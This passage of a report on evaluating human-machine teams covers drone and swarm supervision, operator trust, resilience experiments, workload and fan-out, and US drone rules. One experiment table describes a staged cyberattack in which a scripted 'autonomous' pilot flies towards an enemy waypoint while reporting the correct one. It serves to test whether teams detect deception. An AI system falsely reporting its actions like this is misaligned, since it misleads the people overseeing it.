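Hawley places much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this and emphasised routine drills. He had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

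After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so this under-reliance did no visible harm. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors occurred in tests. He argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. They may need to let it fire automatically against a large salvo of missiles, but they need to check it more closely when many friendly aircraft are in the area.

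### Systems that report their own limits

Operators could adjust their reliance more easily if the system told them when it was likely to fail. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, calls this proficiency self-assessment. In its example, a robot fetches screws for a person building gearboxes and warns that it will probably drop a bin if it tries to pick one up. An evaluator can score such statements at three stages.

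Before a task, the robot may predict how long the task will take or whether it will succeed, and the evaluator later compares the prediction with the result. During the task, the evaluator can check the robot's reports against its progress through the subtasks, how often it has to replan and how many times it repeats an action. The evaluator can also measure forecasting time, the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure. For example, a warning 20 seconds before a drone needs help is of little use to an operator who needs 30 seconds to respond.

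After the task, the evaluator can check whether the robot was least certain where it performed worst. One way is to draw an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the tasks the robot accepts against the share it declines. Suppose the drones' software declines to recommend the 20 routes out of 200 that it is least sure about, and these include seven of the ten dangerous ones. Of the remaining 180 routes, 177 are safe, so accuracy rises from 95 to 98.3 per cent. Declining 20 routes at random would, on average, leave accuracy at 95 per cent.

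Evaluators can also score the software's decisions, giving one point for a safe recommendation, minus 20 for a dangerous one and zero for declining. If the software recommends all 200 routes, of which 190 are safe and 10 are dangerous, it scores 190 − 200 = −10. If it declines 20 routes and recommends the other 180, of which 177 are safe and three are dangerous, it scores 177 − 60 = 117. The result depends on the penalty, so evaluators should set it before the test, according to the harm a mistake would cause.

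Norton and colleagues also propose measuring whether the person notices a warning, understands it and forms the right expectations. They describe their measures as a starting point, and some still lack thorough experimental testing. Self-assessment is also inherently limited by what the robot's sensors detect. A drone without a wind reading from the valley might wrongly report high confidence in a route through it.

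Even an accurate warning may not change what people do. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the machine's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, although the follow-up to Mercado and colleagues' experiment found that it helped people reject bad plans. Prompting people to think before they accept advice, or giving them a second opinion, worked better. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about trained operators. A programme that adds warnings to its drones should therefore test its own operators with and without the warnings, and check that over-reliance falls without a large rise in under-reliance.

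## Testing whether operator and system adapt when conditions change

Routine flights rarely test adaptability, because nobody has to change a plan that works. An operator may see the drones clearly, redirect them quickly and trust them to the right degree every day for a month, yet not know what to do when the valley on the usual route closes. Similarly, a system with only one workable route looks as good as a system with five until something blocks the usual one.

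Only searches in which conditions changed provide evidence of how operator and system adapt, and a long record of success may contain few of them. If wind closes the valley in one search out of 50, a record of 100 searches will contain two closures on average, and there is a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that it will contain none.

The change may also have little to do with the machine's main task. The National Academies describe software that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered only in the field that the clinics' surroundings and working practices were the cause.

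### Who does the adapting

When conditions change, the system may adapt alone, the operator may redirect it, or the two may divide the work differently. The adaptability requirements in the MITRE guide by McDermott and colleagues cover all three, although the guide does not group them this way.

| Who adapts | In the valley | What the guide requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | A drone measures the gusts and plans its own detour | Several ways to recognise a problem and recover from it; staying safe if the operator is absent or the information is wrong |
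| The operator, by redirecting the system | The operator closes the valley and sends all four drones through the next one | A way to enter new details and priorities as they emerge; manual control if the automation fails |
| Both, by redistributing the work | The software takes over the camera pictures while the operator plans routes | Adjusting the automation as demand on the operator changes; slack in the original plan |

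The guide also calls for systems to degrade gracefully, which means losing ability gradually enough for the operator to recover. For example, a drone with a failing wind sensor might slow down and report that its wind readings may be unreliable while it still has enough charge for a detour. If it instead flies normally until the sensor dies, then hands over control at the mouth of the valley, the operator has almost no time to react.

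An evaluator should check whether each backup would still work during the event that makes it necessary. The number of recovery routes can mislead, because one event may disable several of them. For example, if two detours run through valleys that face the same wind, that wind could close both. The guide groups these requirements under the aim of avoiding a common source of failure.

It also matters whether the operator or the drones adapted, because all four drones may get home without the operator's help. In a simulator, evaluators can run the same closure without an operator, then with the drones' own replanning switched off, and then with both available. If the drones do as well without an operator as with one, their success shows that they can adapt, but it isn't evidence that the operator can control them.

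### From disruption to recovery

In a perturbation test, evaluators first run several searches without a disruption and record the results as a baseline. Operators should practise until their results level off, since otherwise ordinary learning can look like recovery. A comparison group that flies the same searches undisturbed also helps evaluators tell learning from recovery.

The evaluators then introduce a failure or surprise at a moment the operator cannot predict. They record when it begins and when the operator first shows signs of noticing it, such as a question about the wind or a command to a drone. After that, they track how far performance falls, who now sends information to whom, which tasks are reassigned, and how long performance takes to return to a level set in advance.

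Suppose the four drones together search eight hectares a minute in calm runs. Operator A is studying a camera image when the valley closes, notices the closure late and reroutes the drones one at a time. Operator B hears an alert, stops all four at once and then reroutes them together. Because the detour is longer, the drones end up searching at 90 per cent of the baseline rate under both operators.

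| Minutes after the closure | Operator A: search rate | Operator B: search rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |

If P(t) is the search rate as a percentage of the baseline, and it changes in a straight line between the times in the table, the total loss over ten minutes is the area between the baseline and the curve:

loss = ∫₀¹⁰ (100 − P(t)) dt.

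For Operator A, this is 60 for the first two minutes, 180 for the next three and 175 for the last five. The total of 415 is equivalent to 4.15 minutes of normal searching, or about 33 hectares. For Operator B, it is 200 + 110 + 60 = 370, which is equivalent to 3.7 minutes, or about 30 hectares.

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 60 points | 100 points |
| Time to reach 90% of baseline | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
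| Total loss over ten minutes | 4.15 minutes of searching | 3.7 minutes of searching |

Operator B's search rate fell further, but B recovered sooner and lost less overall. An evaluator who reported only how far the rate fell would pick the wrong operator. The definition of recovery matters just as much, because if it required 95 per cent of the baseline, neither operator would recover while the valley stayed closed.

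The curve measures only searching, so evaluators should report lost drones and the lowest remaining charge separately. Stopping the drones used up battery charge, and the average could still look good after a crash if the other three drones searched quickly. A flat curve may mean that operator and system coped well or that the disruption was too mild to matter. Evaluators could find out which by running the same disruption with nobody at the controls and replanning switched off.

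### Flying with a synthetic teammate

Much of the experimental work on such disruptions comes from a simulator at Arizona State University, where a team of three operates an unmanned aircraft. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the aircraft and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. They communicate by text chat, and each sees information that the others need.

*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) analysed two experiments in which the navigator and photographer believed that their pilot was an autonomous agent, or "synthetic teammate". The pilot was really an experimenter in another room who followed a script, so the researchers could make the "agent" fail in the same way for every team. The script also copied the poor language skills of a real software pilot from earlier research.

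The first experiment had 22 teams, each with two participants. They flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, the first without failures. Each later mission included an automation failure, such as a blank display, and an autonomy failure, in which the pilot misunderstood a message or flew on before the photographer was ready. The second experiment had 30 teams, which flew five missions in one day and met some harder problems. Four of them show the range:

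| Failure | What happened | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display | Flight data disappeared for seven minutes | Send the photographer the data from another screen |
| Pilot's comprehension | The pilot used the wrong speed and height for the target | Repeat the correct settings until the pilot applied them |
| Communication cut | The photographer could not message the pilot | Pass messages through the navigator |
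| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting the correct one | Notice the deception, report it and get back on course |

In each case, the team also had to take a good photograph before time ran out. Passing messages through the navigator changes how the work is divided, and repeating the settings redirects the machine. The experiments provide little evidence of how well a machine adapts by itself, because the pilot followed a script.

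*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used the second experiment to compare three kinds of training, with ten teams in each group. One group had standard training. In another, the pilot set an example during practice by sending and requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The third group learned that the agent made mistakes and that they should be persistent with it.

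Teams that had practised with the quicker pilot were more likely than those with standard training to overcome autonomy failures, but training made no significant difference to whether teams overcame automation failures. The warning did not significantly improve success with either type. The researchers had expected the pilot's example to help with automation failures and the warning to help with autonomy failures. Teams that had received the warning rated their trust in the pilot higher on a single question at the end, but their scores on a longer questionnaire did not differ significantly.

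Training with the quicker pilot also changed how teams communicated. Johnson, Demir and colleagues divided the number of times team members offered information by the number of times they requested it. A high ratio suggests that members anticipate what the others need. Teams that had trained with the quicker pilot had higher ratios than both other groups, and they photographed targets more efficiently than teams with standard training.

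This fits the idea that anticipating needs helps a team adapt, but the study compared types of training, so it does not prove that the higher ratio caused the better results. Scores rose in all three groups as the missions went on, which also shows why improvement from practice can be mistaken for recovery. Lematta (2019), in a thesis on teams that flew ten missions with a synthetic pilot, found that high-performing teams had more unique interactions than middle-performing ones.

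### Measuring how a team reorganises

A team's results show that it recovered but not how. To measure the change in coordination, Grimm and colleagues recorded 39 features of the team and aircraft every second, such as whether the aircraft was climbing and who was sending a message. Each combination of features counts as one state. They then calculated the entropy of these states, a measure of variety, over a moving two-minute window:

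H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the window that the team spends in state i. Entropy is zero if nothing changes, and two if the team divides its time equally among four states.

The reasoning comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as its surroundings demand. For example, an operator with only one route home has no response when that route closes. Grimm and colleagues therefore measured the time from a failure until entropy first became unusually high, until it peaked, and until it was last unusually high. These times follow Hoffman and Hancock's 2017 account of resilience as enacting a change, adapting and recovering. Demir, McNeese and colleagues also based their measure on Hoffman and Hancock's approach in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*.

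Teams reorganised more during failures than during routine flight. In the first experiment, they reorganised most when the pilot failed, less when a display failed and least when nothing was wrong. However, the increase was about the same for strong and weak teams, so the amount of reorganisation did not indicate which teams would cope.

Speed seemed more useful, though the evidence is patchy. In the first experiment, Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 correlations between their timing measures and the teams' results. Thirty-two were statistically significant, but about ten would be expected by chance if the measures were unrelated. Only three were stronger than 0.3 in either direction, and these linked quicker changes in the aircraft's behaviour to better handling of targets when the pilot failed. When the automation failed, teams that succeeded tended to reorganise slightly more slowly.

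In the second experiment, reorganisation time correlated at about −0.5 with some measures of performance during the cyberattack and a combined failure, but there were no significant correlations for the communication cut. With 30 teams, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 in magnitude to be significant, so any significant result would have looked substantial.

The method has two further weaknesses. Grimm and colleagues set the threshold for "unusually high" from the data recorded during the failure itself, so that they could measure all three times for every failure. The method therefore identifies a start, peak and end even if the team does nothing useful. Entropy also measures only variety, so a drone operator who panicked and clicked on everything could score as high as one who was skilfully rearranging the work.

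Their separate resilience score subtracts a team's efficiency on the target affected by the failure from its efficiency on the next one, so a team can score higher because the failure hurt it more. One team's efficiency was 938 during an autonomy failure and 974 afterwards, for a resilience score of 36. Another's dropped to 622 and then reached 935, for a score of 313. A team that did badly on both targets would also get a low score, as the first team did.

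Grimm and colleagues sorted teams by their usual pattern across failures. They counted 29 that did well on both targets, nine that did badly and then recovered, 19 that did badly on both, and none that did well and then badly. These figures add up to 57, but the two experiments had only 52 teams, so the counts are best treated as approximate. Sorting the teams is still more informative than the score alone because it distinguishes resisting a disruption from recovering after one.

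### Validation since 2022

In 2022, the National Academies called an earlier version of this method, by Gorman and colleagues, promising, but wanted more research to develop and validate ways of designing and evaluating resilient human-AI teams. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2020 Army Research Laboratory report, Huang, Cooke and colleagues had similarly proposed team measures for robotic combat vehicles, including measures of resilience, and said the measures still needed testing.

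Grimm and colleagues' analysis partly provides that validation by showing that the measure responds to failures and sometimes tracks performance. But Gorman and Cooke co-wrote it, both experiments used the same simulator, and the participants were aged 18 to 36 and came from the university and the surrounding area. The experiments did not test whether the measure works for trained drone operators or for a machine that adapts by itself. For now, evaluators have better reason to rely on direct measures, such as when the operator noticed a failure and how much searching was lost, and to use entropy only to find moments worth examining.

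### Whether a planned disruption can be a surprise

All these tests face the objection that an evaluator can only stage what someone has already imagined. In the second experiment, the researchers had worked out a solution to every failure beforehand and timed the failures so they would not overlap. Participants met two failures in each mission after the first, so they had good reason to expect more. A team may become skilled at handling staged failures without getting better at handling real surprises.

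The National Academies explain that rare events often involve subtle interactions that nobody anticipated. At Melbourne, three problems coincided: the wind was strong, the pilot did not know that a wind display existed, and a command reached no aircraft. An evaluator might have tested each one without thinking to combine them.

Varying the scenarios helps test whether operators can adapt. People outside the design team can write a pool of disruptions, including combinations, and mix them with uneventful runs. Evaluators can then give most weight to each operator's first encounter with a disruption, before the operator has learned how to respond. Using many disruptions leaves less evidence about each one. If 20 operators each meet one of ten disruptions, each disruption gets only two trials, so the results support a conclusion about the pool as a whole but not about any one disruption.

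Evaluators can also push the system past its design limits. Huang and colleagues compare resilience to a stress–strain curve, which shows how a material stretches under a growing load until it breaks. For the drones, evaluators could raise the simulated gusts in steps from 8 to 16 metres per second, passing the limit of 12. The operator has some warning if the search rate falls steadily, but none if it stays at 100 per cent until 12 and all four drones then go down.

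The same approach lets evaluators test how the operator copes with an effect without guessing its cause. They can remove a route, halve the remaining charge or cut communication with one drone, which covers many causes that nobody has listed. The tests will not cover a drone that reports a false position with no sign of uncertainty unless evaluators include misleading information as well as missing information.

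Records from operations contain surprises that no evaluator designed. The National Academies recommend a repository where users and supervisors can record erroneous, unusual and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They also cite the engineer John Allspaw's argument that the search for anomalies should start in development and continue in service. However, people can report only what they notice, and they may not report a change that they handled easily. Without reports of these successes, evaluators cannot calculate the share of surprises that operators handle well. Automatic logs of every rerouting would help by capturing some of the unreported cases.

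Evaluators can use these records in simulator tests by replaying an incident for operators who have never heard of it. The Melbourne sequence would suit this well. Once instructors start teaching the incident, operators can rehearse their response to it, so evaluators need a new one.

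## How many vehicles one person can control

The operator in the search example supervises four drones, but nothing so far shows that one person can manage four. Each extra drone covers more ground but takes some of the operator's attention. An operator who does well with two drones may therefore miss alerts and deadlines with eight.

The usual starting point is fan-out, an estimate of how many vehicles one person can control at once, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that fan-out depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below a chosen minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the vehicle.

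When the operator finishes with drone 1, it can manage alone for the neglect time. During that time the operator can deal with NT/IT other drones. Adding drone 1 itself gives

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = (NT + IT)/IT.

Suppose each drone can search for 90 seconds (the neglect time) before the operator must spend 30 seconds (the interaction time) checking its pictures and adjusting its route. Fan-out is then (90 + 30)/30 = 4. Designers could raise it to 10 by tripling the neglect time to 270 seconds or by cutting the interaction time to 10 seconds.

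Fan-out also depends on the minimum performance the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator lets a drone drift further off its search pattern before counting this as a failure, neglect time and fan-out both rise, even though neither the drones nor the operator has improved. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the minimum.

### When drones have to wait

With four drones, the operator in this example is busy every second, and the arrangement works only if the drones need attention in strict rotation. But two drones will sometimes need attention at once, and one will perform below the minimum while it waits.

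Queueing theory gives an idea of how long. Suppose neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 90 and 30 seconds, and the operator helps one drone at a time, in the order they need it.

| Drones | Chance that the operator is busy when a drone needs help | Average wait | Waits of more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 s | 0% |
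| 2 | 25% | 7.5 s | 3% |
| 3 | 47% | 18 s | 10% |
| 4 | 65% | 31 s | 19% |

If it is acceptable for the mission that one wait in ten lasts more than a minute, the operator can control three drones. If only one wait in 20 can last that long, the operator can control two, half the original estimate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike. When they differ, an evaluator can add up the share of the operator's time that each one needs, IT/(NT + IT). Each drone in the example needs 30/120, or 25 per cent, so four need all of the operator's time. If one drone develops a sensor fault and needs help after 30 seconds instead of 90, its share rises to 30/60, or 50 per cent. The total is then 125 per cent, so one operator can no longer give all four drones the time they need.

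The formula also assumes that one vehicle's need for attention does not depend on another's. The change of wind breaks this assumption because it affects all four drones at once. Suppose each is 75 seconds from the valley and takes 30 seconds to reroute. The operator would reroute two drones in time, but would not finish with the third until 90 seconds or the fourth until 120. Even an operator limited to three drones, the limit that allowed for random waits, would lose one. A play that reroutes all four drones with one command would avoid the problem.

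Vehicles that work together can also need more attention than vehicles that work separately. Taranta and colleagues cite the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they are independent, but it can grow faster when they need close coordination.

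Vehicles may also get in one another's way. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) studied a fleet of 44 ground robots and 139 aircraft that shared a small launch area. The vehicles' satellite positions could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team spaced them five metres apart. An aircraft that could not find a clear path had to hover while it planned another, which drained its battery. In such a fleet, each added vehicle can shorten the neglect time of the others, so fan-out estimated from one or two vehicles will be too high.

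A universal limit on how many vehicles one person can control is not practical. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that this number varies widely with the task, the interface and the vehicles' behaviour. Evaluators therefore need to test a particular operator, system and task, and to check both how hard the operator is working and whether the job gets done.

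### Measuring workload

Two operators may both keep four drones on course, one easily and the other with no capacity left to handle a surprise. Workload measures are meant to detect this difference. Too little work can also be a problem, because operators' attention fades.

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on scales such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It is inexpensive and widely accepted, but people complete it from memory after the task, when it is too late to lighten their load. A single rating for an hour-long search may also fail to show that the operator could not cope for two minutes of it.

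Evaluators can instead ask for workload ratings during the task. For example, an experimenter might say "visual" every ten minutes, and the operator might answer with a number from 1 to 7. The ratings show how workload changes over time, but asking for them interrupts the operator, as awareness questions do.

Physiological measures can estimate workload without asking the operator questions. Hunt and colleagues list brain activity, variation in the time between heartbeats, and pupil size among the signals that researchers have tried. These can provide an almost continuous estimate, but stress or movement also makes the heart beat faster. None of the three approaches measures workload directly, so agreement between them is more convincing than any one result.

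Workload can also depend on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips in which one of the simulated drones disappeared, and asked them to report its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, ratings were generally the same or lower just after a slight increase and the same or higher just after a slight decrease. These differences faded when the number changed by eight or more.

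The effects were modest, and watching for a missing dot is much simpler than running a search. Still, the result is a reason to vary the order in which operators control different numbers of vehicles, because a rating for 12 drones may partly depend on whether the operator has just controlled 10 or 14.

### One commander and a hundred robots

By the fan-out formula, one person who spends 30 seconds on each interaction can control 100 vehicles only if each vehicle can manage alone for 99 × 30 seconds, or nearly 50 minutes. Despite this apparent obstacle, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

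The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA paid teams to develop swarms for urban combat. At the final field exercise, in November 2021, small ground robots and multi-rotor aircraft searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, for printed markers that stood for enemies, explosives and useful information. Some markers could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to go to a medic or return to the launch area.

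The swarm's commander worked in a building with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The first vehicles went out under a prepared mission plan. The commander then called plays, or "tactics" in the team's terms, such as surveying a building, and the software could choose suitable vehicles nearby.

By handling vehicles in groups, the commander could exceed the limit that the formula suggests for separate vehicles. According to Brown and Adams, surveying one building took five aircraft, four for the sides and one for the roof. If a commander handled 100 vehicles in groups of five, each of the 20 groups would have to operate without the commander's attention for only nine and a half minutes, while the other 19 groups got 30 seconds each. That is just within the aircraft's battery life of ten to 20 minutes.

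Adams and colleagues measured workload in 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles because of rain. Two commanders took turns. They wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, its variability, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined the data into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

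Of 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. The highest was 70. But overload did not follow the number of vehicles in any simple way, as these four shifts show:

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles planned | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13 November | First | 74 physical, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
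| 16 November | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | Second | 27 physical | 2.3% |

The first commander was overloaded more often with 26 vehicles than with 94, while the second was overloaded more often with the larger swarm. The missions, weather and equipment also differed between shifts, so these figures cannot show how the number of vehicles alone affected overload.

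The triggers of overload are more informative. On 16 November, the team was performing for distinguished visitors and wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16 per cent of estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The commander was issuing extra tactics to free blocked vehicles and trying to work out which had finished their tasks and which had been neutralised. An overload lasting three minutes and 35 seconds came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

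The longest overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, and the communications network kept failing while the commander tried to issue tactics to them. Fan-out would not have predicted this overload, because the extra work came from the faults, not the size of the swarm.

The commanders' own accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them individually. During one shift, he had to make sure he launched only simulated aircraft, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people in the launch area. He also described sending commands when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old. Both commanders found that talking to teammates added to their work.

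The overload figures are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, which may underestimate the workload of supervising a swarm. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress pushed the estimates up. On 16 November, the software sometimes rated the second commander's physical workload above 60 when the commander was not active enough to justify it.

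Short periods of overload can also matter a great deal. An operator who is overloaded for only 3 per cent of a search will lose drones if the wind changes during those minutes. Network failures and bad weather make overload and danger more likely to coincide, because they add work and hazards at the same time.

The exercise is good evidence that one expert can direct about 100 capable vehicles through high-level commands. It is weaker evidence about ordinary operators, because both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The largest totals for a single commander included simulated vehicles and covered every vehicle used during a shift, not all of which were active at once. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the computer that passed on commands, so a ratio of 100 vehicles to one commander leaves out some of the people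 the swarm needed.

The other OFFSET team, Taranta and colleagues, reported that one user controlled even more physical vehicles, 174 in total, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

### Delivery drones over Dallas

Wing, a commercial drone delivery company, worked with Oregon State University to simulate its flights around Dallas and Fort Worth. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) compared the same pilots under two conditions, one with 25 to 30 drones in flight and one with a target of 80 to 100. Seven Wing pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because of incorrect simulator settings.

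Each of the remaining six pilots completed two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first trial, three pilots had drones flying from ten launch sites and three had drones flying from 24, and both groups had about 30 drones in the air. In the second trial, all six had drones flying from 24 sites, with an average of 76 in the air, slightly below the target. The average was 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

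The trials alternated ten minutes of routine flying with ten-minute problems. A crewed aircraft came near the drones in the first problem, and two did in the second. In the third, the weather became bad enough that the pilot should have stopped further deliveries. The pilots wore sensors like those used in OFFSET, plus an eye tracker and armbands that recorded muscle activity, and they rated their workload twice every ten minutes.

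| Average workload | About 30 drones, 10 sites | About 30 drones, 24 sites | About 76 drones, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from sensors (overload at 60) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings, scaled to 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

Before the trials, Adams and colleagues had built a model that assumed workload would grow with the logarithm of the number of drones:

w = a(1 + r ln n),

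where a is the workload from one drone, n is the number of drones and r sets the rate of growth. With their value of r = 0.5, going from 30 drones to 90 raises workload from 2.70a to 3.25a, or by about 20 per cent. A model in which each drone added the same amount would triple it.

Even the logarithmic model greatly overestimated workload. Once it included the problems and the researchers' questions, it predicted average workloads of 78 with the smaller number of drones and 92 with the larger, both well into overload, whereas the sensors measured about 29. The pilots also rated their workload as low, which suggests that the model was wrong and the sensors were roughly right.

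### Whether the study debunks the theory

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the traditional theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The results are evidence against a simple version of that theory, in which each added drone brings a fixed amount of work, but they do not show that the number of drones has no effect.

The order of the trials is one reason. Every pilot controlled the larger number of drones second, after an hour's practice with the displays and the problems. If practice lowered workload by five points and the extra drones raised it by five, the average would not change and the extra drones would seem to have no effect. This concern is realistic because many pilots said their workload felt higher at the start, when they did not know what to expect. The researchers also credit learning for the pilots' better answers to awareness questions in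 the second trial. Starting half the pilots with the larger number would have helped separate the two effects.

Six pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the change in workload differed between pilots with a standard deviation of seven points, and the average change was zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be

0 ± 2.57 × 7/√6 = ±7.3 points.

The result is consistent with a true rise of seven points, about a quarter of the pilots' average workload, but not with the 31-point rise needed to reach overload. To claim that the extra drones made no important difference, the researchers would need to decide in advance how large a rise would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below it. With a margin of five points and the same spread, that would require at least 11 pilots, even if the measured average change were exactly zero.

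Adams and colleagues had calculated that six pilots would give them an 89 per cent chance of detecting certain medium-sized effects. The calculation does not cover smaller effects and cannot correct for the order of the trials.

Workload was reliably higher with more drones in only one case, when two crewed aircraft approached. The difference was tiny, appeared mostly in the later minutes, and came nowhere near overload. The statistical test also used hundreds of successive estimates from the same six people, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. But the effect appeared during one of the more demanding problems, where the number of drones would be most likely to matter.

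Pilots could have answered most of the awareness questions correctly without understanding the situation. They answered 93 per cent correctly with fewer drones and 96 per cent with more. Every ten-minute segment had the same three questions: which aircraft was behaving most erratically, whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes, and whether the pilot expected to change its operation in that time. In the routine and weather segments, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display as an answer to the first question. "No" was the right answer to the other two in every segment except the last, where it was right only if the pilot had already paused deliveries. Someone who always named any visible aircraft and answered "no" to the other two questions would therefore have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, or 78 per cent.

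The weather problem was a better test, and the pilots did worse on it. In the first trial, a line of text changed to show the wind rising from 12 to 22 knots. More than two minutes later, four of the six pilots got the next question wrong, apparently because they had not noticed the change or had not yet paused deliveries. Three of them also got the following question wrong, more than five minutes after the change. The weather display was makeshift, which may have made the change harder to notice. But the pilots made these errors with only about 30 drones in flight and a workload well below overload, so a low workload score does not establish that the operator knows about the wind.

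The pilots' job also helps to explain why the number of drones mattered so little. Wing's drones fly their deliveries without help, and the pilot's main decision in the trials was whether to stop more of them taking off. Of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays, 71 per cent went to the map of crewed aircraft, which does not become busier when Wing launches more drones. In fan-out terms, each drone's neglect time was so long that adding more drones made little difference. This would not hold for drones that needed a person to check their pictures every 90 seconds.

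Phase II of the project was supposed to vary other factors, such as the size of the area and how densely the drones fill it. No Phase II results appear to have been published. Oregon State University's October 2025 article *Drones for disaster response* describes a related study led by the same researcher, but does not call the study Phase II. Certified pilots each supervised four large simulated aircraft fighting a wildfire. The pilots had to send commands to individual aircraft, answer the radio and keep clear of other traffic.

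The pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered at once from distant places. The article gives no figures, so the size of the drop is unclear. Wing's pilots handled a very similar situation with 76 aircraft. The most likely explanation is that the pilots with four aircraft had more to do for each one and also had to follow the radio.

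### What the rules allow

US rules set a limit regardless of these differences. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers small commercial drones, prohibits one person from operating more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Under this rule, the operator of the four search drones would need a waiver. In *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi UAS Components*, ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this as a limit on both commercial and public safety flights.

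The FAA has drafted a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that the proposed rule could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, provided that regulators get the safety arrangements right. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Operators cannot know how many aircraft the rule will let one person supervise until the government publishes the final text.

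A limit of one aircraft per person is simple to enforce, but it applies equally to a delivery drone that needs almost no attention and a firefighting aircraft that needs a great deal. A higher fixed ratio would have the same fault and could be unsafe for the more demanding aircraft. Regulators could instead ask each company to show how many aircraft its operators can handle when several need help at once, the network is failing and the weather is getting worse. Wing's study was partly meant to inform the FAA, but Wing has a commercial interest in higher ratios, so regulators would have good reason to ask for an independent repeat with more pilots and a balanced order of trials.

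## Evaluating command and control with autonomous systems

Unlike Wing's pilots and the operator of the search drones, a military commander rarely deals with aircraft directly. In command and control (C2), the commander sets an aim, assigns forces, follows events and changes orders. Staff officers turn the aim into plans, and other people carry them out. Autonomous systems can be part of this chain both as vehicles that receive orders and as software that helps write them.

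Suppose a naval commander has to protect a disabled ship until a tug arrives, and tells the staff to keep unknown boats away without disrupting civilian traffic. Planning software proposes positions for six unmanned vessels, a staff officer picks a plan, and a watch officer supervises the vessels. When one vessel turns towards an approaching boat several hours later, the commander may be asleep. The commander still has some control if the vessel's action fits the commander's aim and someone awake can stop it, but an evaluator cannot establish this by testing one person at one screen.

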